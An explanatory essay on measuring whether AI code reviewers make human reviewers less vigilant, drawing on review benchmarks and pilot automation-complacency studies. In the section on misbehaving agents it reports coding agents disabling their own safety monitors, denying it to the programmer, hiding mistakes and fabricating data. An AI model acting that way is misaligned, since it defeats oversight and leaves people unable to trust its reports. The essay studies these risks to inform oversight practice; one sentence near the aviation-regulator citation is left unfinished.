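# Measuring whether AI code review makes human reviewers less vigilant

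## What is AI code review, and what do human reviewers still do?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change joins the shared code. In the older form, called code inspection, a group met to go through the code, with fixed roles such as moderator and reviewer. The modern form is lighter and happens in writing. The author opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and colleagues comment on particular lines until they accept or reject it. Since about 2025, many teams have added an AI reviewer, a language-model system that reads the pull request and comments on it or approves it. In most teams, people still review as well. If they start to look less closely, the team could lose the parts of their work that the AI reviewer doesn't cover.

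### One pull request, from submission to merge

Suppose a developer writes a function that downloads an invoice from a payment provider. The provider limits how many requests a customer may send. If the customer exceeds the limit, the provider returns error code 429, "too many requests", usually with a Retry-After header that gives the number of seconds to wait.

```python
def fetch_invoice(url):
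    while True:
        reply = http.get(url)
        if reply.status == 429:
            sleep(int(reply.headers.get("Retry-After", 0)))
            continue
        return reply.json()
```

This works as long as the header is there. If the provider leaves it out, the wait is zero seconds and the program keeps resending the same request immediately, with nothing to stop it. This kind of fault is common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, a post about the AI reviewer in its Copilot assistant, presents a comment on almost the same loop as an example of useful feedback.

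The developer opens a pull request, and the automated tests run. The only test for this function passes. It uses a fake server that first returns a 429 with a two-second Retry-After header, then a successful response. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the developer overlooked the possibility of a missing header when writing both the code and the test.

Next, an author can request a review from Copilot, an AI reviewer, much as they would from a colleague. GitHub says the review usually takes under 30 seconds, and more than 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. The AI reviewer reads the changed lines (the "diff"), can search the rest of the repository, and posts comments. It may flag the `sleep` line and suggest a cap on the number of attempts, or it may post nothing, which GitHub says happens in 29% of Copilot's reviews. When it posts nothing, the pull request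 looks the same whether the code is fine or the AI reviewer missed the fault.

A colleague then reviews the change. If the AI has commented on the loop, the colleague has to judge whether the comment is right and whether the author's repair fixes the problem. If it hasn't, the colleague is the last check, and will find the bug only by considering what happens when the header is missing. The colleague also has to consider the change as a whole, including whether the company already has a shared function for retries. The author revises, the colleague approves, and the change merges. If the loop still has the bug and takes down a server three weeks later, the bug is an escaped defect, meaning one that passed review and was discovered after merge or release.

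Approving a pull request on GitHub used to be a human step. By default, a Copilot review is still only a comment and does not count toward the approvals a repository requires. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot give approvals that do count, either for a whole organisation or only for chosen file paths. Whatever the setting, every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request looks ready to approve. The colleague may therefore see a favourable assessment of the invoice function before reading any of its code.

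### What review is for besides finding bugs

Reviewers also read code to understand it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They list knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership among the goals of review, along with catching defects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, add onboarding newcomers and governance. One engineer in Newman and colleagues' study hesitated to hand review to an agent because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

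Design is the other large part of human reviewers' work, and it seems to be growing. In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their own reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The interviews suggest two causes. Some reviewers trust the AI to catch small faults, so they feel free to focus on broader concerns. Others have so many large pull requests to review that they have time for little else. Both kinds of reviewer would write fewer comments about loops and headers, so a team can't tell from a drop in such comments alone which kind it has. In the survey, 62% also said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, though respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase.

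Finally, review determines who is accountable for a change. On GitHub, if a repository requires approvals, a developer who asks GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to write a change cannot provide one, so someone else must. Organisations differ sharply on whether a human must review changes. Newman and colleagues note that OWASP's and Debian's guidelines require human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review.

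### AI as author and AI as reviewer

AI can write the change in a pull request, leaving people to review code that no person wrote. It can also review the change, so that people see its comments, or see that it made none, while forming their own view. Research often conflates these two roles, partly because they occur together. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that agents now start 40% of pull requests on GitHub, and GitHub (2026) has extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own agent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. Their count of AI reviews is a lower bound because it includes only agents that leave a recognisable signature. Most of the activity dates from 2025.

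In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) started from the theory of automation complacency and followed 669 developers before and after coding agents were introduced to their repositories. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which could suggest that reviewers had become less vigilant. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. The agents in the study wrote code, and the study did not compare reviews with and without comments from an AI reviewer.

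In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examine AI review of agent-written pull requests. Pull requests with comments only from review bots were merged 45% of the time, compared with 68% for those with comments only from humans. These rates don't measure how carefully anyone read the pull requests.

Studies of how people review AI-written code give only indirect evidence about the effects of AI review. A person may skim AI-written code because there is too much of it or because they trust the agent that wrote it, and both can happen without an AI reviewer. An AI review gives them a different reason to skim, because it can substitute for their own reading. Many teams adopt AI authors and AI reviewers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one changed how their human reviewers work.

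### How common AI review is in late 2026

The most quoted figure is from a LeadDev survey, in which 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*). The survey included 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and gains if buyers come to think of it as normal, so the figure deserves some caution. The figure is also a share of respondents, and the share of pull requests reviewed this way could be much lower.

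In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. 74% always or usually have a human verify what an AI review tool flags, which guards well against false alarms but not against bugs the tool missed. When asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% named the person who requested the change and only 14% named the person who approved it.

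Other figures vary because they measure different things. According to GitHub, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its site in early 2026. In an earlier 2026 report from LeadDev, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before. The 28% and the 47% come from different survey questions, so they do not show a trend. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, where staff have wide access to AI, 93% had seen a review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI to review. They also cite a mid-sized company where AI review has largely replaced human review.

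### How many bugs AI reviewers find

How much checking a person should still do depends on what the AI reviewer misses. The best current measurement is a benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026). It contains 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source repositories. Reviewers had caught half of them in discussion before the change merged. The other half were merged, and the researchers traced each one back from its later fix to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer received the repository as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. A panel of three language models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug.

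The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Copilot's command-line tool, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Each review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. The system found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The comparable figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the study's February 2026 starting point, was 47.7%. The newest model tested dates from July, so today's best system would probably score higher.

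On 800 further tasks from the private code of one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because only 23% of those bugs are visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source set. Finding the rest requires knowledge of other files, the project's history or how the program behaves when it runs. The AI reviewers were also less likely to catch bugs in large changes. Across the six frontier models whose failures the researchers broke down, the AI reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described it as correct. A hurried human could make the same mistake, which is a reason not to assume that people will catch whatever the AI reviewer misses.

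The benchmark counts bugs found but not false alarms. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives only a hint about false alarms. It covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted suggestions from human reviewers more often than suggestions from AI agents. Yang and colleagues also state that humans alone catch 50% of the benchmark's bugs, but this doesn't measure how well people review, because they drew half the bugs from those that reviewers had caught. Their figure of 82.1% for humans and the best agent combined likewise counts all of that half, plus 64.2% of the other half.

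### Vigilance, complacency, automation bias and deskilling

Vigilance is how well a person keeps looking for rare faults over time, as shown by the faults they catch. For example, if a reviewer reads forty sound pull requests and the forty-first contains an endless retry loop, the test of vigilance is whether they catch it. The time they spend on the page and the number of comments they write are at best indirect signs of vigilance.

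Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. If an AI reviewer has been shown to catch nearly every misspelled variable, a human reviewer who stops looking for them is being sensible, which is called calibrated reliance. The same reviewer would be complacent to also stop asking how a change affects other parts of the system, because AI reviewers do much worse at that. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Some of them may have been complacent, but others may have reviewed the code well enough.

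Automation bias is following an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the AI reviewer posts nothing about the invoice function, and the colleague approves it without asking about the missing header. In an error of commission, the AI reviewer posts something false and the colleague accepts it. For example, it might comment that Retry-After is in milliseconds and propose dividing by a thousand. If the colleague agrees, the program will wait two thousandths of a second instead of two seconds. One engineer described this pattern to Newman and colleagues, saying that people change working code to satisfy comments that look plausible but make no sense.

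Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and it shows when the aid is absent. For example, if the AI reviewer is out of service for a day, a colleague who would have spotted the loop five years ago may try hard to find it and still miss it. Deskilling differs from complacency because more effort may not fix it. A complacent reviewer who is told that these seven lines contain a bug will probably find it, but a deskilled reviewer may not. A developer who never learned to find such bugs is not deskilled, though the effect on the team is the same. Some developers have only reviewed code since AI-assisted coding arrived, including 8% of Newman and colleagues' respondents.

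## What would have to fall for vigilance to have eroded?

A team that adopts an AI reviewer can catch more bugs than before even if its human reviewers have become less vigilant. To detect that decline, the team has to measure what people add to the AI's findings.

### The team's catch rate

Let a be the AI reviewer's catch rate, the share of all defects that it finds. Let h be the human reviewer's catch rate on AI misses, the share of the remaining defects that the human finds. If the team fixes everything that either of them finds, then:

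team catch rate = a + (1 − a)h

Suppose 100 defects enter review, and a human working alone would find 50 of them. The AI reviewer finds 70, so a is 0.7. The human finds 15 of the other 30, so h is 0.5 and the team catches 85. A year later, the human relies more on the AI and finds only 4 of the 30. Now h is 0.13, but the team still catches 74. A manager who compares this with the years before AI will see 24 more defects caught, but won't see the 11 that a more careful reviewer would have added.

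If the AI's catch rate is higher than the human's unaided rate, u, the team catches more defects than the unaided human would, even if the human finds nothing. If the AI's rate is lower, the team does worse than the unaided human only when h falls below (u − a)/(1 − a). For example, if u is 0.5 and the AI finds 40 of 100 defects, the human must find at least 10 of the other 60 to match the old total. If the human finds only 4, the team catches 44.

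However, the team can still get worse at catching one kind of bug. Say 20 of the 100 defects involve several files, and the unaided human found 10 of those and 40 of the other 80. The AI reviewer finds 4 of the 20 and 66 of the 80, and the human then finds 2 of the defects the AI missed in each group. The total is again 74, but the team now catches 6 of the defects that involve several files, where the human alone caught 10. If those are the bugs that take down servers, the team is worse protected than before, although its overall catch rate has risen by almost half.

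The formula also assumes that people act on every correct finding. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled readers of breast X-rays who work with a computer that marks suspicious features, and allowed for readers who go wrong even when the computer is right. In code review, this means multiplying a by the share of correct AI comments that people accept. If reviewers dismiss one correct comment in ten, the team in the example loses 7 of the 70 defects the AI finds. If the human adds only 4, the team catches 67, fewer than the 70 it would catch by accepting all the AI's findings without human review.

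Strigini and colleagues also show why a better aid may help less than expected. In their invented but realistic example, readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the computer marks them and 18% when it doesn't. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. Cutting the computer's failures tenfold on the easy cases, which are 90% of the total, lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. By the same logic, an AI reviewer helps most with bugs that people rarely find unprompted.

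### What to compare the human's catch rate with

A low h doesn't prove vigilance has eroded, because the bugs the AI misses may be hard for anyone to find. The right benchmark is how many of the same bugs unaided reviewers find. If they find 15 of the 30 AI misses in the example, a colleague who finds 4 is falling far short, but if they find only 5, the colleague is doing almost as well as they are.

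Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 real bugs suggests that the bugs AI misses are also harder for people to catch. Claude Opus 5 missed 281 of the bugs, and their figures imply that the original human reviewers had caught 102 of those, or 36%. Of the 719 bugs that the model found, the humans had caught 398, or 55%. The code changes date from 2015 to 2026, so most of these reviewers worked without AI review. How the researchers chose the bugs affects the exact percentages but not the direction of the gap. A team that compared 36% on AI misses with 50% on all bugs would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become careless.

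Upgrading the AI reviewer can produce the same illusion. The same human reviews catch about 39% of the bugs missed by the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 and about 43% of those missed by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the difference may be chance, but a better AI reviewer probably leaves harder bugs behind. Comparing h before and after an upgrade can therefore mislead unless the team also checks how many of the new misses unaided reviewers find.

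The benchmark can miss a loss of skill across the whole team, because the unaided reviewers will also do badly and h will look fine by comparison. To detect this, the team needs an older record of the unaided catch rate on bugs of similar difficulty. If the unaided rate has stayed the same but h is below the benchmark, misplaced trust is the likely explanation. If the unaided rate has fallen, the team may have a deskilling problem. One code-review experiment allows a rough estimate of h, but finding the cause of a change takes a study that compares similar reviewers with and without the AI.

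### Stricter criterion or lost ability?

Catch rates leave out the times a reviewer objects to sound code. Signal detection theory counts both these mistaken objections and the correct ones, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 changes that contain a bug and 100 that are sound. Objecting to a faulty change is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each change gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the reviewer objects when the evidence passes a threshold.

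Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty changes from sound ones. It is the distance between the average evidence from each group, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A stricter criterion means that the reviewer demands more evidence before objecting, and so objects less often. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

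d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

| Reviewer | Hits per 100 faulty changes | False alarms per 100 sound changes | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI reviewer | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 40 | 6 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Later, with a lost ability | 40 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The reviewer catches 40 bugs in both later cases, so only the false alarms distinguish them. A reviewer who has only adopted a stricter criterion can still tell good code from bad as well as before, and could return to 50 hits with 10 false alarms by flagging weaker suspicions. A reviewer who has lost some of that ability would raise about 22 false alarms to get back to 50 hits.

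In everyday work, though, low sensitivity may reflect skimming rather than lost ability, because a reviewer who skims gathers less evidence, which also lowers d′. To tell the two apart, the team has to switch the AI off and ask the reviewer to look carefully. Small samples are also a problem, because the z-score of the hit rate is infinite if a reviewer catches all of five planted bugs, or none. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of bugs, and estimating sensitivity across several tests.

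A detailed AI review could affect either quantity if a colleague reads it before the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models that check recommendations, sets out two hypotheses about long, rigorous-looking records of work. Such a record might make errors harder to spot, which would lower sensitivity, or it might give the checker more to doubt, which would lead to more objections, including to sound work.

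### When checking less is the right response

An AI reviewer gives people a good reason to adopt a stricter criterion, because it leaves fewer bugs for them to find. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes a formula for the best threshold. Adapted to code review, it is:

best threshold = (sound changes ÷ faulty changes) × (stakes on a sound change ÷ stakes on a faulty change)

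The stakes on a sound change are the value of leaving it alone plus the loss from a false alarm. On a faulty change, they are the value of a hit plus the loss from a miss. The threshold is a likelihood ratio, so a threshold of 9 means the reviewer should object only to something at least nine times as likely to appear in a faulty change as in a sound one.

Suppose the stakes are equal and 10 of every 100 changes contain a bug. The best threshold is then 90 ÷ 10, or 9. If the AI reviewer finds 7 of the 10 bugs and developers fix them, 3 faulty changes remain and the best threshold rises to 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. A reviewer who finds half of the bugs present now catches 1.5 per 100 changes instead of 5 for the same effort. Cutting back on reading for this reason is calibrated reliance. But a reviewer who wrongly believes that the AI finds 95% of bugs is complacent, and would set the threshold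 at about 199, six times too high.

Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* computes one for people in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Applied to earlier data, its model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit complacency as an explanation.

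A team can also shift its effort toward the bugs people are relatively good at finding. In a regression that adjusted for other features of the bugs and the code, Yang and colleagues found that, relative to AI agents, human reviewers did better on maintainability problems and worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. A reviewer who spends less time on retry loops and more on whether the next developer will understand the code may therefore be using the AI well, even if h for retry loops falls.

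### The case for dropping human review

If AI reviewers keep improving as fast as they did between February and July 2026, erosion will matter less over time. When the AI catches 95% of defects, a human with an h of 0.5 catches another 2.5 per 100, and a drop in h to 0.13 would let fewer than 2 more through. At some point, the hours people spend on review would do more good in design or testing.

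There is also evidence that people can make results worse. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that, in experiments, people and AI together often do worse than the stronger of the two would alone, as happened in the example above when reviewers dismissed correct comments. They caution that the largest analysis mostly pools experiments from before today's language models, often with simple classifiers. They conclude that people should move toward specification, verification and oversight, which for a software team would still include some review.

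The weak point in this case is the AI's catch rate, because teams measure it on known bugs. A benchmark built from human fixes cannot include bugs that neither people nor AI noticed. Much of the code in Yang and colleagues' benchmark also predates coding agents. When one model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, both may misinterpret the task in the same way. If an author and a reviewer each miss 30% of possible faults, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same ones.

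The benchmark suggests that the models share blind spots as reviewers, though it doesn't test them as authors. In a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Pooling three of its runs raised this to 53.6%, while pooling three different models reached only 52.8%. If the models had very different blind spots, the mixed group should have done better, unless the agent that merged the findings discarded good ones. In one case, Claude Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

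Human reviewers also share blind spots with the AI, as their lower catch rate on the bugs it misses shows. A second reviewer adds most when they make different errors from the first, so a person who starts from the AI's summary may add less.

### Misbehaving agents and accountability

Ordinary bug benchmarks also leave out agents that misreport what they did. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI coding agent removed its safety monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. In September, the company had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes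 two incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover until months later.

These reports show that an agent's own account of a change can be false, and wrong descriptions are known to mislead AI reviewers. The reports don't show how often such incidents happen, or whether an AI reviewer would have caught them. OpenAI's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that its automated monitoring can miss issues and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The threshold formula also implies that a reviewer should object on much weaker evidence to a change to monitoring or access rights than to a routine fix, because missing a bad one could do serious harm.

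Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. In the paper's own survey, the willingness of 239 practitioners to review AI-written pull requests depended partly on whether someone would own the code after the merge.

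But an approval does little good if the reviewer doesn't look at the code. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. If a reviewer finds only 4 of the 30 bugs the AI missed, the other 26 still reach users, even if the reviewer can take the blame for them.

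Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports review without people only for narrow, low-consequence pull requests. For consequential changes, they want an accountable human to make the final decision. A team that follows this advice can accept a low h on routine fixes, but it needs evidence that its reviewers still find what the AI misses in payment code or access rights. An average over all pull requests won't provide that evidence.

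## What did research on pilots find about monitoring and manual skill?

Airlines automated much of their routine flying decades before software teams had AI reviewers. Researchers have since tested whether people watch automation closely enough, which is relevant to complacency, and whether pilots can still fly without it, which is relevant to deskilling.

### The operator who steps in only when something goes wrong

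*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to the operators of an industrial plant when a computer takes over its control. The designers automate what they can, and leave people to watch the computer and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can change a setting with a few well-timed actions, but after a long period of only watching, they may overcorrect like a beginner and make the plant swing around its target. Operators also take over mostly when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

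Operators who rarely control a process by hand also get worse at diagnosing its faults, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. A software team whose senior reviewers learned the work before AI review is in a similar position.

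Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A code reviewer could tick off a checklist the same way. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get practice. The paper drew on earlier studies but reported no new experiment, so its warnings still needed testing.

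*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) opens with an accident that fits Bainbridge's account. The crew of an Airbus A321 switched off the autopilot to land by hand at East Midlands airport, but kept using the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering. They had not selected its approach mode, so it didn't prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly too high. The crew noticed, switched off the flight director and continued on the basic instruments. They still had room to recover, but the aircraft swung back and forth across the correct path, lost too much speed and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor. We can't tell from the accident alone whether the pilot had lost that skill or never had enough of it.

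### Why steady automation gets less scrutiny

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how well people catch an automated system's misses. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults simultaneously steered with a joystick, managed fuel, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected one, it turned on a red light and fixed the fault. When it missed one, the light stayed green and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

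For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for half of these participants and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, participants with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of its misses, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group improved but still didn't match the alternating group. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same pattern in a study of 40 people,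 with the gap clear after about 20 minutes.

The researchers explained this using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People who repeatedly see a device behave the same way form an early view of it and stop revising that view. They are less likely to do this with a computer whose performance keeps changing.

A sensible shift of effort is a less likely explanation. The constant group watched the gauges less but did no better at steering or fuel management. The researchers had told both groups to concentrate on those two tasks, so the instructions could explain some neglect of the gauges but not the difference between the groups. Members of the constant group also did not adjust to the computer's actual error rate. Those whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions caught no larger a share of its misses than those whose computer missed 2 of 16. The subgroups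 were so small that a modest difference could have gone undetected, but if people had matched their reliance to the error rate, the difference should have been large.

Complacency also depended on whether people had other tasks to do. When participants in the 1993 study only had to monitor the gauges, they caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

### Following the aid, alone and in pairs

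None of these experiments had a group that did the monitoring without a computer throughout. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, included such a group. Eighty students flew a similar simulation with 100 events that required attention, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It was right on 88 events, gave no alert for 6 and was wrong on 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

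| Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students without the aid received no wrong instructions, so they have full marks in the third row. The aid improved the total, just as an AI reviewer can raise a team's catch rate while its human reviewers contribute less. Students with the aid caught 59% of the six events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. Those events were therefore easy to catch, and the drop reflects automation bias rather than difficulty.

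The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A survey that asks developers how accurate they think the AI reviewer is could therefore miss the problem, because people can underestimate an aid's accuracy and still leave the checking to it.

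Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 other students, all of whom had the aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no significant difference to either kind of error. Explaining automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but did not reduce errors of omission. For code review, this suggests that a warning might help developers question a bad AI comment without helping them find a bug the AI never mentioned. A second human reviewer may also add little if both rely on the same AI review.

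Another remedy is to hold people accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this on professional pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change performance. In a later analysis, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful in general, so the result doesn't show that an employer can create the same effect by naming someone as responsible.

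Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) are more hopeful in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors ask developers at AI companies to explain AI-assisted work without AI help, and that work stop if the developers can't. Citing earlier research by Mosier, they expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more. The null result with pilots is a reason for caution, but an audit that can halt a project may motivate people more than an experimenter's instructions do.

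### Which flying skills last

Regulators worried about lost skill as well as poor monitoring. The UK Civil Aviation CAA's *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004)

A paper from a national aviation regulator draws separate conclusions about crews who accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly and crews who lose manual flying skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During arrival, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying by hand, compared with 8% when the automation flew, though the difference could be due to chance.

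The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the computer that follows the aircraft's position and manages the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, which suggests they remembered how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot finished without an error.

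The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed off course or height, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
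| False airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was in time. A code reviewer might likewise notice that a retry loop looks odd but not ask what happens when the header is missing. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

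About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose the skills the computer replaces when they stop following what it does. But easily distracted pilots might do badly during the test without having lost any skill, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

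The study also tested each pilot only once. All 16 said they had trained extensively with radio beacons, so some loss is likely, but nobody had measured their earlier skill. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment with a baseline, which trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' handling of the controls held up, but their memory for procedures and similar cognitive skills had declined significantly. Airline pilots may decline more slowly because they still supervise the tasks they no longer do by hand.

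### Recent practice and long experience

Other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. In Ebbatson's simulator tests, an examiner judged that a significant proportion of pilots of highly automated aircraft flew poorly by hand. The pilots' performance depended more on how much they had recently flown by hand than on their long-term experience of hand-flying. Gillen (2010) also reported in *Diminishing Skills?* that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their licence.

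In the largest of these studies, *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. The researchers compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time, so other differences between the long-haul and short-haul fleets may have contributed to the gap.

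These results don't necessarily contradict those of Casner and colleagues, who studied only 16 pilots and counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Pilots can stay within such limits and still fly less precisely than they used to. A team that tests its reviewers only on obvious bugs could miss a similar decline in their skill.

### What carries over to code review

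In the experiments, a gauge malfunction disappeared after ten seconds, so a person who was looking elsewhere could not catch it later. Code reviewers can take as long as they want to look for a bug because it stays in the pull request. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display therefore doesn't apply to code review, though a long run of pull requests without bugs might have a similar effect.

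On the other hand, checking an aid was much easier in the simulations than it is in code review. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge they knew was accurate. A developer may have to read several files to find out whether the AI reviewer missed something, and has no perfectly accurate source to consult. If people skip even a glance at a gauge, developers may well skip a check that takes twenty minutes.

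Reviewers usually have their own work waiting, which resembles the conditions that produced complacency. They might do well when they have nothing else to do, so a team that tests them only then could miss the problem. The team would learn more by measuring them during an ordinary working day.

Code review compares worst on feedback. Bainbridge noted that people who control a process by hand often see the result within seconds and can correct their own mistakes. A reviewer who approves the faulty invoice function may learn of the bug three weeks later, or never if someone else fixes it. The reviewer then has little chance to learn that the AI missed the bug or that they read the code too quickly.

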